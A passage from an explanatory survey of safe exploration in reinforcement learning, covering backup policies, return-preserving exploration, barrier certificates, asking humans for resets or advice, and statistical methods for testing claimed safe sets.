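| 1 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 10.03 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.90 | 2.18 | 9.59 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.86 | 3.26 | 9.16 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 8.74 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 5.20 | 5.94 | 8.33 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 6.24 | 7.13 | 7.93 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 6.86 | 7.84: fatal | 7.54 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 6.86 | | 7.17 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 6.18 | | 6.82 |

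The current reward gives almost no warning. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 0.8, the reward is 3.22, and the maximum at that fuel level is 3.24.

Hans and colleagues therefore replace the sum of future rewards with the lowest reward still to come:

Q_min(s, a) = min min{ r, max Q_min(s′, a′) },

where the outer minimum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum runs over the next action a′. This has the same form as the equation from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with the reward as the margin. For the doomed turbine, the best action has a value of about −1.40, which is below the fatal threshold of −1. If the humming starts at 0.70 instead, the best value is about −0.83, so the agent can still save the turbine.

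The agent can use this equation to learn a backup policy from recorded transitions. To judge a new action, it estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took that action and then followed the backup policy. It does this by fitting a quadratic curve to nearby results, which works only if the lowest reward changes smoothly from state to state.

The agent explores in levels so that it doesn't have to extrapolate far. The starting state has level 0. When the agent discovers a new state by trying an action, that state gets a level one higher than the state before it. If the agent discovers a new state while the backup policy is in control, the level stays the same. The agent tries every action it considers safe in all the states of one level before moving to the next.

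Hans and colleagues ran the method with two backup policies. One was a simple existing rule that raises the fuel at or below 0.4 and cuts it otherwise. The agent learned the other from a teacher's demonstration of 324 transitions. Neither run had a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the state space. The short demonstration produced a less protective policy, so the agent in that run rejected some actions unnecessarily and covered less of the state space.

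Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, a standard learning algorithm, then used the collected data to find a policy with an average reward of 1.166 in both cases, which equals the optimum to three decimal places. Holding the fuel at 0.5 with minimal humming earns exactly 1, so the best policy has to spend some time at higher fuel levels and cut back before the humming builds up. To match the optimum, the agent had to learn enough about the dangerous region to use it.

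However, the turbine has only two state variables and no randomness, and the agent started with a backup policy or a teacher. Hans and colleagues say the size of the errors in the safety estimate is an open question. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) addresses uncertainty more directly by giving the agent interval estimates of its dynamics. The agent also searches for temporary backup policies as it explores, so it doesn't need a single one for the whole state space. It avoided the dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor simulation, but systems with more complex dynamics, such as an aircraft controlling its altitude, required an extended version of the algorithm.

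### Going only where one can come back

Another approach is to restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a skier who avoids a valley with no lift back up. They add the restriction because many exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other. A helicopter that can crash violates this assumption.

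An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. The same return policy has to work across the models that the agent considers possible, so it isn't enough for each model to contain a way back. For example, if the way home is on the left in one model and on the right in another, and a wrong turn can't be undone, the agent has a way back in both but doesn't know which turn to take.

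Averaging the models would hide this kind of danger. Suppose a rover at the foot of a slope can either climb it on every attempt or never climb it, and both are equally likely. An average model gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, so it predicts a 99.9% chance that the rover will get out within ten attempts. The true probability is 50%, however often the rover tries. Moldovan and Abbeel make a similar criticism of the method of Hans and colleagues, which relies on a best estimate of the dynamics and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

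Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their method calculates a lower bound on the probability of return and explores only where this bound is high enough. This keeps the safety guarantee but rules out some acceptable moves. In one of their examples, the true chance of getting stuck is 20%, but the method estimates it at 40%.

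They tested the method on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, which they divided into squares of 20 metres. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but could climb only 5°. They measured how much it reduced the uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
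| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the restricted rovers, those allowed more risk learned more. A safety requirement of 1.0 was impossible to meet on this terrain. These results come from a single area, but the researchers also found that adding the safety requirement in randomly generated grid worlds increased the share of the map that the agent explored.

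Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the return rule with smoothness. Their agent knows where each action leads but doesn't know which states violate the constraint. Each state has a safety value r(s), which must be at least a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of r in the states it visits, and it assumes that r changes by at most L per unit of distance. It starts from a small set S of states that it knows to be safe, and adds a new state s if all of the following hold:

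1. Some state s′ in S has a value so high that s must be above the threshold too: r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) > h, where d is distance and ε is the measurement accuracy.
2. The agent can reach s in one step from S.
3. The agent can get back from s to S through states that meet the first condition.

It then measures the most uncertain of the states that might help expand S, and repeats. This method starts with a few safe states and adds to them, whereas the exact method for computing the safe set starts with all non-violating states and deletes the irrecoverable ones.

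Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm, SafeMDP, never visits a violating state. They also prove that, after a finite number of measurements, it finds every state that any algorithm could certify under these rules at accuracy ε. The theorem requires a Gaussian process with error bands wide enough to contain the true safety values.

One test of SafeMDP used the heights of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach within 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return rule quickly reached a state with no safe way to continue. A version with the return rule but no slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe climb.

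This is good evidence that the agent needs both rules, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee. The researchers used narrower error bands than the theorem requires, aiming for safety at each measurement rather than over the whole run. They also tuned the terrain model to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. A rover on an unknown planet would have to get these settings right without a trial run.

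### Harmless moves that the return rule forbids

The return rule is stricter than a rule to stay in the safe set, because an irreversible step can be harmless. Suppose a rover on a small plateau can drive down a bank that it can't climb back up, into a wide valley where it could work indefinitely. The valley is in the safe set, but the return rule keeps the rover on the plateau unless it finds another way up.

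An earlier version of the 2012 paper, also by Moldovan and Abbeel and with the same title, requires only that the agent can eventually undo its moves, perhaps by a long detour. A move that the agent first rejects can therefore become acceptable once it has seen enough of the map to find a way back. Seeing more of the map doesn't help if the move is one-way.

A less strict rule would let the agent enter any region where it can stay forever without a violation. The rover could then drive into the valley, but after that it could never learn more about the plateau. The return rule preserves the agent's access to other regions as well as its safety, and whether that justifies the extra restriction depends on the task. A rover sent to map a whole area needs that access, whereas a delivery robot may only need to arrive intact.

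### Growing a certified region

Luo and Ma use the less strict rule. Their algorithm, called CRABS, learns a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that proves one particular policy safe. The certificate must meet three conditions:

1. h ≥ 0 at the starting state.
2. h < 0 at every state in the violation set.
3. From any state with h ≥ 0, every next state that a calibrated model predicts under the policy also has h ≥ 0.

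A policy that meets these conditions starts in the region where h ≥ 0 and never leaves it. The certificate's conditions apply to the action the policy takes, whereas a control barrier function only requires that a suitable action exists.

CRABS represents h with a neural network whose form guarantees the first two conditions. To train it for the third, the algorithm searches for states in the certified region from which the model predicts a possible exit, and adjusts h to remove them. It then repeats a cycle:

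1. The agent collects data with random variations on its current policy. It takes a varied action only if the model predicts that the next state will stay in the certified region, and otherwise uses the certified policy.
2. It retrains the model on the new data.
3. It learns a new certificate, with a penalty for giving up parts of the old region.
4. It improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy certified.

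The certified region grows as new data make the model more precise. Luo and Ma point out that safety critics such as the one in Recovery RL can't achieve zero violations during training, because they learn what is dangerous by comparing safe and unsafe trajectories. An agent with a model can predict a fall without first having fallen.

CRABS was run four times on each of four tasks involving a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of the tasks, the agent had to go near the limit to earn a high reward. CRABS had no violations in any task, whereas the four methods it was compared with had many. Even on the pendulum, which has two state variables, the other methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. CRABS earned reasonable rewards, although an algorithm without safety constraints earned more on two tasks.

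The count of zero violations covers only what happened after CRABS started. By then the agent already knew the violation set and the starting state, and it had a safe policy that earned little reward. Luo and Ma got this policy by running an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm for 100,000 steps, checking it every 10,000 steps and keeping the first version that was safe. That run had no protection against violations, so on a real machine it could cause damage. For the two cart tasks, they also trained the first model on 500 safe trajectories, which they made by adding noise to the safe policy. An engineer who already had a safe controller could skip the unprotected run, but would still need a way to collect the first data.

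CRABS has no formal guarantee either. It uses five neural networks as its model and treats their five predictions as the full set of possible next states, so its model, like SMBPO's, may not be calibrated. The search for exits can also miss some. Luo and Ma say they don't aim for an end-to-end guarantee, and that an accurate enough model is harder to learn in systems with more variables. Their tasks have two to four variables, few enough to compute the boundary on a grid if the dynamics are known.

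### A helper who undoes mistakes

An agent can be allowed to make mistakes and learn from them if a person can repair the damage. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, consider robots that get stuck, such as an arm that knocks an object off the table. They call a state irreversible if the robot can't return from it to where it started. Even if nothing is broken, someone has to put the object back before learning can continue.

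PAINT reduces the helper's work. When the helper resets the robot, they also label which of its recent states were irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the helper only needs to find where the change happened. They label the middle state of the trajectory, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a trajectory of 200,000 states, this takes about 18 labels.

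The agent uses the labels to train a classifier and requests a reset when the classifier classifies its current state as irreversible. It also learns to avoid such states through a penalty, much as SMBPO does for violations. In some tasks, it takes random actions for a while once it predicts that it is stuck, to collect more examples of irreversible states. Random actions are reasonable when a robot is next to a fallen mug, but they could injure a person standing nearby.

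Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks, with five runs each:

| Task | Irreversible event | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping it out of reach | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 |
| Half-cheetah running | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 |

Methods that need a label for every state would have used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million on the half-cheetah task. The robot needed 80 resets for the mug task and 124 for the peg task, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Requests became rarer as training went on.

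The classifier makes both kinds of error. In the maze, it correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places from which the agent could easily return. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because it narrows the search, but it would be a handicap if the goal later moved. They also warn that the classifier may not recognise irreversible states that the agent first meets late in training, which could leave the agent stuck for a long time without asking for help.

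### Asking before acting

An agent has to ask before it risks damage that nobody can undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation before it acts. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe on that step. It aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the payoffs, so all its information comes from the mentor.

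This aim is much stricter than the usual one in learning theory, which only requires the average loss per step to approach zero. A learner that makes 1,000 errors in a million steps does very well on average, but a single error may be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of steps on which it asks the mentor must approach zero.

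The agent needs to reuse the mentor's advice, so the paper assumes "local generalization", a type of smoothness. If the agent in situation x takes the mentor's action for another situation x′ instead of π(x), the mentor's action for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.001, for example, advice from a situation 3 units away adds at most 0.3 percentage points of risk. The agent should therefore ask the mentor when it is far from every situation it has asked about before.

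Even with this assumption, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose share of questions approaches zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The positive result, in which the extra risk and the share of questions both approach zero, requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that the agent knows in advance and that is simple enough for an ordinary learner to master when errors are harmless. The class must have either finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make, or finite VC dimension, a weaker limit on complexity. In the VC case, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places.

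Because an agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to reward in the 2025 paper. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process with infinitely many states and no resets, where it may make errors it can't undo. They measure regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so any reward lost by entering Hell counts as regret even if the agent then acts as well as it can. Under similar assumptions, both the regret and the number of questions to the mentor grow more slowly than T.

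A number of questions that grows more slowly than T can still be large. If it grew as T^0.9, for example, the agent would ask about 250,000 questions in a million steps. The paper's bound on regret grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions used to compare states. With four dimensions, halving the bound on average regret takes about 1,000 times as many steps. With 14, as for a seven-joint robot arm, it takes about a billion times as many. These are worst-case figures, and a real task may be far easier, but they make the theorem more a proof of what is possible in principle than a practical training method.

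The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because the agent learns to do nearly as well as the mentor does. If the mentor drives into obstacles, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues note that the agent can do better than its mentor in earlier work by Kosoy, which assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world. That result requires a mentor that takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* also leaves exploration to a mentor, and proves that its agent comes to perform at least as well as the mentor.

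Asking for advice, like sending an alarm to a human supervisor, helps only if the answer comes in time. Moldovan and Abbeel put the communication delay between Earth and a Mars rover at 16.6 minutes. That delay is acceptable for a parked rover but too long for advice about braking a moving car.

### What a safe explorer can't find out

An agent that never leaves the safe set collects data only from inside it. As with an overcautious filter, the agent never observes whether the states it avoids are recoverable. More data from inside may expand the region it treats as safe, but how far depends on what it assumes about states it hasn't visited.

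Suppose a SafeMDP rover drives along a row of squares whose safety values are 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5 above the threshold, so the whole row is safe. The rover measures each value to within 0.2 and assumes that the value can change by up to 2.5 from one square to the next. It can certify the lowest square from the one before it, because 3 − 0.2 − 2.5 = 0.3. But from the lowest square, the next value could be as low as 2 − 0.2 − 2.5 = −0.7, so the rover stops there. It never explores the last three squares, even though they are all safer than the one it stops on. Perfect measurements wouldn't help, because 2 − 2.5 is still negative.

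If the rover assumed a maximum change of 1.5 instead, it could cross the low point and explore the whole row. But if the true maximum were higher, it might certify a square that violates the constraint. The rover can't safely find out which assumption is right by driving on, because it could enter such a square.

An agent can learn about places it hasn't visited if it knows enough about how its world works. The toy car can measure its brakes at low speed with plenty of room. If it assumes that they work equally well at every speed, it can calculate the boundary for a speed of 30 without going near it. In a similar example from the earlier paper by Moldovan and Abbeel, a self-driving car checks its brakes in rain or snow only when it is safe. But if the brakes fade at high speed, no test at low speed will reveal it, and the car will put the boundary in the wrong place.

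## Testing a claimed safe set

After a test run with no failures, an engineer might conclude that the policy rarely fails, that the safety filter prevents failure, or that the estimated boundary of the safe set is correct. Each of these claims needs its own test.

To test the policy, the engineer runs it from the states in which it will normally start and counts violations. A filter needs a harder test with a bad task policy, such as one that acts at random or heads for the nearest obstacle, because the filter rarely has to intervene when the policy is careful. To test the boundary, the engineer has to check whether individual states on both sides of it are classified correctly.

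One claim can hold while the others fail. A toy car that never exceeds speed 1 may never crash, even if its estimated boundary for speed 5 is badly wrong. A filter that requires a gap of 46 at speed 5 prevents crashes at that speed even though its boundary is off by 35 units. A filter with an exact boundary can still allow a crash if it checks only the current state. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that evaluates actions, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening, and a fault in any of them can cause a violation. Their benchmark therefore measures the accuracy of each boundary separately from the safety and task progress of the filtered system.

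### Two errors with unequal costs

In a false safe error, the claimed safe set includes an irrecoverable state, and a violation follows if the agent enters that state. In a false irrecoverable error, the set excludes a state that the agent could have survived, which reduces reward and closes off part of the state space. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) accept this loss of performance and design their method so that its remaining errors tend to be false irrecoverable errors.

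The penalties for violations and unnecessary refusals determine how sure the agent should be that a state is recoverable before accepting it. If the penalty is 1,000 for a violation and 1 for an unnecessary refusal, accepting is worthwhile only when the probability that the state is irrecoverable is below about 0.1%.

Published error rates are easy to misread because papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), a false positive is a state outside the viability kernel that the estimate classifies as safe. Pflueger and Everett use the term for a safe state that their method classifies as unsafe. *DODGER* (2026), a paper on training robots to navigate among moving obstacles, uses it the same way.

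Papers also use different denominators for their error rates. Suppose a region contains 100 safe states and 900 irrecoverable ones. If an estimate accepts 90 of the safe states and 9 of the irrecoverable ones, it accepts 1% of the irrecoverable states, but 9% of the states it accepts are irrecoverable. *VertexCBF* (2026), which trains neural control barrier functions, divides false safe errors by the number of accepted states and false irrecoverable errors by the number of rejected states. *DODGER* divides false irrecoverable errors by the size of the unsafe set, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

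### Why a good score barely tests the boundary

Suppose a policy starts far from danger and comes near the boundary in one episode out of 1,000. A test of 300 episodes then has a 74% chance of containing no such episode, in which case its result would be the same whether the boundary was right or badly wrong. This is even more likely with better policies because they stay away from states near the boundary.

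Tan and colleagues demonstrated this on their cart-pole task, CartPole. A violation occurs when the pole tilts by 12° or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre. They turned each learned value function into a candidate control barrier function h and measured two things on sampled states:

- **Validity** is the share of states where h meets both conditions for a control barrier function, with α set to 0.1: h is negative at violations, and from an accepted state some action keeps it from falling too fast.
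- **Coverage** is the share of states with h ≥ 0, which are the states that the estimate accepts.

The measures are useful only together. A function that rejects every state has a validity of 100% and a coverage of zero.

The researchers trained each type of network five times. They then used it to screen random actions over 100 episodes:

| Network | Steps under its own policy (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage | Steps when screening random actions |
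|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 48% | 77% | 9.4 |
| Output limited to the possible range | 500 | 75% | 48% | 21.3 |
| Also trained on violating states, output not limited | 465 | 60% | 60% | 21.3 |

The plain network had the highest coverage despite its poor boundary, but this is not necessarily a strength, because coverage rises with every doomed state included in the estimate. The network with both improvements reached a validity of nearly 100% and constrained random actions best.

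This is an early result on one task with four state variables. The values behind the two averages of 21.3 also varied a lot between training runs, with spreads of 14.4 and 11.2. The result still shows that a good task score can coexist with a very bad safe-set boundary.

An estimate can have a validity near 100% and still place the boundary wrongly at nearly every speed. Suppose an estimate for the toy car uses h = d − v(v − 1)/2, which accepts gaps one unit too small. With speeds from 0 to 30 and gaps from 0 to 500, only two of the 15,531 states break a condition. These are the crashed states with d = 0 at speeds 0 and 1, which the estimate accepts. Validity is therefore 99.99%, but the estimate also accepts 29 irrecoverable states, one at each speed from 2 to 30. Each of them passes because braking leads to another accepted state, even though continued braking ends in a crash. Tan and colleagues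 describe validity as statistical evidence, not proof.

### Comparing with a grid

When a system has few state variables, an engineer can compute the boundary of the safe set on a grid and count both missed unsafe states and false alarms. *VertexCBF* does this for the seven of its test systems that have at most four variables. *DODGER* compares its safety critic with a grid solution for a car with three state variables. The critic flagged 94.7% of the states that the grid solution marks as unsafe, and its false alarms covered an area 8.9% as large as that unsafe set. For a rival method, the figures were 71.2% and 18.5%.

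However, *DODGER*'s actual navigation model has five variables, and the paper describes grid computation as impractical for it while the robot is moving. The comparison is evidence that the learning method can find a boundary, but the boundary the robot relies on remains unchecked.

The grid solution can itself be wrong. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a viability kernel computed at a finite resolution may include unsafe states. Jang and Xiao allow for this by counting a state as a false safe error only when it is unsafe by more than the grid's tolerance. An engineer can also halve the grid spacing and treat any state that switches between safe and unsafe as undecided.

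### Starting near the boundary

Without a grid, the engineer can test the set by running simulations from chosen states. Suppose an estimate accepts the toy car at speed 5 whenever the gap is at least 6, but the true minimum is 11. If the engineer picks starts at random from the accepted gaps up to 1,000, only five of the 995 (gaps 6 to 10) are false safe, and 300 starts have a 22% chance of missing all five. If the engineer picks from gaps of 6 to 15, half are false safe, and ten starts have a 0.1% chance of missing them all.

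*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* draws about half of its starting states from inside the estimated safe set and half from outside, so that even a small set gets enough tests. Each simulation follows the policy given by the learned function. A run counts as a false safe error if it starts inside the set and leads to a violation, and as a false irrecoverable error if it starts outside and avoids one.

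Both counts depend on that policy. A poor policy will fail from many rejected states from which a better one could recover, so the false irrecoverable rate will look low. The paper therefore warns that a low rate is no evidence that the estimated set is close to the largest possible one. A poor policy also inflates the false safe rate, because it fails from accepted states that are recoverable.

The paper and *VertexCBF* both add a third measure, the effective safe volume, which is the share of the state space that the estimate accepts and the simulations confirm as safe. This measure exposes empty sets. An estimate that accepts nothing has no false safe rate, and both papers leave such training runs out of the average. If four runs out of five produced empty sets and the other made no errors, the average false safe rate would be 0%, but the average effective safe volume would be one-fifth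 of the successful run's volume.

### Searching for counterexamples

Random starts can miss a small dangerous region, so a tester can also search for the worst case. For a control barrier function h, this means searching for an accepted state from which even the best action makes h fall too far. Low training error does not make this search unnecessary. Jang and Xiao prove, for systems without disturbances, that a function can satisfy the reachability equation at almost every state while never falling below the true value, so any error overstates safety.

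Their own search covers arrangements of obstacles as well as states. This would normally be hopeless, because a scene can contain any number of obstacles in any positions. But a robot with top speed v can't travel further than vT in a time T. If the designer also caps the safety margin at δ, obstacles more than vT + δ away can't affect the value. The program therefore has to search only over the robot's surroundings within that distance, which it represents with at most six discs. (It merges nearby obstacles into larger discs if there are more, which can only make the estimate more cautious.)

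Jang and Xiao fed the worst cases from the search back into training, then tested the result on twelve kinds of obstacle layout for a simulated car. They report that, within the six-disc limit, their method was the only one of seven to pass their checks for false safe states and collisions. These checks were rightly separate from the search, because a search already used in training is likely to find little when reused as a test.

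A repaired safe set also needs a new test. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* notes that the standard method for refining a learned value function can expand the accepted set into unsafe states before it converges, and proposes a version that first shrinks the set.

A verification program can go beyond searching and prove that the conditions hold at every state in a region, but it needs a model of the dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation limits the size of the network.

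### Bounding the remaining error

If the search finds no errors and a proof isn't feasible, the engineer can still put an upper bound on the failure rate by testing independent starts from the accepted set. If 1% of starts in the set lead to failure, the chance that 300 independent starts all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

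Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. If k of N starts fail, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k.

With N = 300 and β = 0.05, one failure raises the bound to 1.6% and three raise it to 2.6%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 starts without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

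Allowing a few failures in testing can make the certified set larger. Lin and Bansal tested a learned boundary for three cars that must avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables. An earlier method accepted only sets with no observed failures. Lin and Bansal relaxed the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, which increased the volume of the certified set by about 45%.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the starts. In the example with gaps of 6 or more at speed 5, about 0.5% of the accepted states are false safe, so the estimate meets a 1% limit. But if the task policy holds speed 5 until the filter intervenes, the gap shrinks by 5 at each step, so every approach from further away lands on a gap between 6 and 10 and ends in a crash.

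The trials also have to be independent, so 300 steps of one episode do not count as 300 trials. The tester also cannot keep trying candidate sets until one passes. If 20 candidate sets each have a true failure rate of 1% and are each tested on 300 fresh starts, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass without a failure. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes this risk negligible even for thousands of candidates but requires about 12 times as many successful starts as 95% confidence does.

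Some papers instead use conformal prediction, which calibrates a learned predictor on held-out data. Lin and Bansal prove that its usual form reduces to the same kind of bound. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) also finds that the two approaches give identical estimated sets when their settings match. Neither approach limits the other kind of error. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set can meet its promised probability without being close to the full set it is meant to approximate.

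### What a rescue proves and a failed rescue does not

In a deterministic system, one successful run proves that the agent could avoid violation from its starting state for as long as the run lasted. If the run ends somewhere the agent can stay forever, such as a parked car at d = 1, it proves that the starting state is in the safe set. When outcomes are random, a single successful run shows only that avoiding violation is possible.

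A failed rescue proves only that one sequence of actions failed. At d = 11, v = 5, the toy car survives the next five steps only by braking at every step. A tester who picks braking, holding or accelerating at random at each step has a 1 in 243 chance of braking all five times. The chance that 100 such attempts all fail is therefore about two in three, even though the state is recoverable.

For the toy car at d = 10, v = 5, the tester could try all 81 sequences of four actions, and if every one ends in a crash, the state is irrecoverable. A seven-joint arm with three settings per joint has about 10¹⁶⁷ sequences of 50 actions, which is too many to try, and with continuous actions there are infinitely many. In these cases, showing that a state is irrecoverable requires an argument that covers every action at once, such as the fact that no choice keeps the toy car further back than full braking.

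Pflueger and Everett build this asymmetry into their filter, which rejects an action whenever its search for a way back fails. They compared it with a perfect collision detector over 300,000 short trajectories of a simulated robot among 15 obstacles. The filter never accepted a violating state, but it wrongly rejected safe ones 264,064 times when the planner had to return to within 0.075 of the previous position. With a tolerance of 0.15, this fell to 27,974. A looser tolerance also weakens the proof, because the filter can count the robot as having returned to a safe state when it has only come close.

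The reference set used to test a claimed safe set can also be incomplete. Jang and Xiao could not compute the true safe set for a quadrotor with ten state variables, so they counted a state as safe if at least one of about 1,000 sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. This set is smaller than the true one. The states it omits are probably the hardest to save, so a method may seem to recover more of the safe set than it does.

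### Common faults

When a test finds errors, their pattern often indicates the cause. If the horizon is too short, lengthening it changes the result. In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a planner for a simulated car avoided violations more often as its horizon grew. With a precomputed safety value function as a final constraint, the same planner was safe in all but one trial, regardless of horizon.

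A tester can look for model error by varying the model. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) repeatedly samples the edge of the region from which a backup controller should recover, changing the model's parameters by 5% each time. It finds no false safe states but acknowledges that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. Such a test also can't reveal an effect that the model omits.

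A correct boundary can become wrong when the system changes. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) tests for this by changing a simulated car's speed and steering after training, and compares a fixed filter threshold with one that adapts as the car drives.

| Fault | How it shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon too short | Accepted states survive the test but fail soon after its last step | Double the horizon and see whether more accepted states fail |
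| Model error | Accepted states survive in the simulator but fail on the real system | Compare predicted and actual next states near the boundary, and repeat the test with altered parameters |
| Discounting | The estimate catches fast failures but misses slow ones, or the boundary moves when γ changes | Test states with a long time to failure, and retrain with γ closer to 1 |
| Missing state variables | The same recorded state and actions lead to survival in one run and violation in another | Look for unrecorded differences such as load, temperature or battery charge, and rule out random noise |
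| Changed dynamics | Violations or filter interventions become more common after a long quiet period | Repeat the boundary tests after wear, a new load or a change of surface, and track the model's prediction errors |
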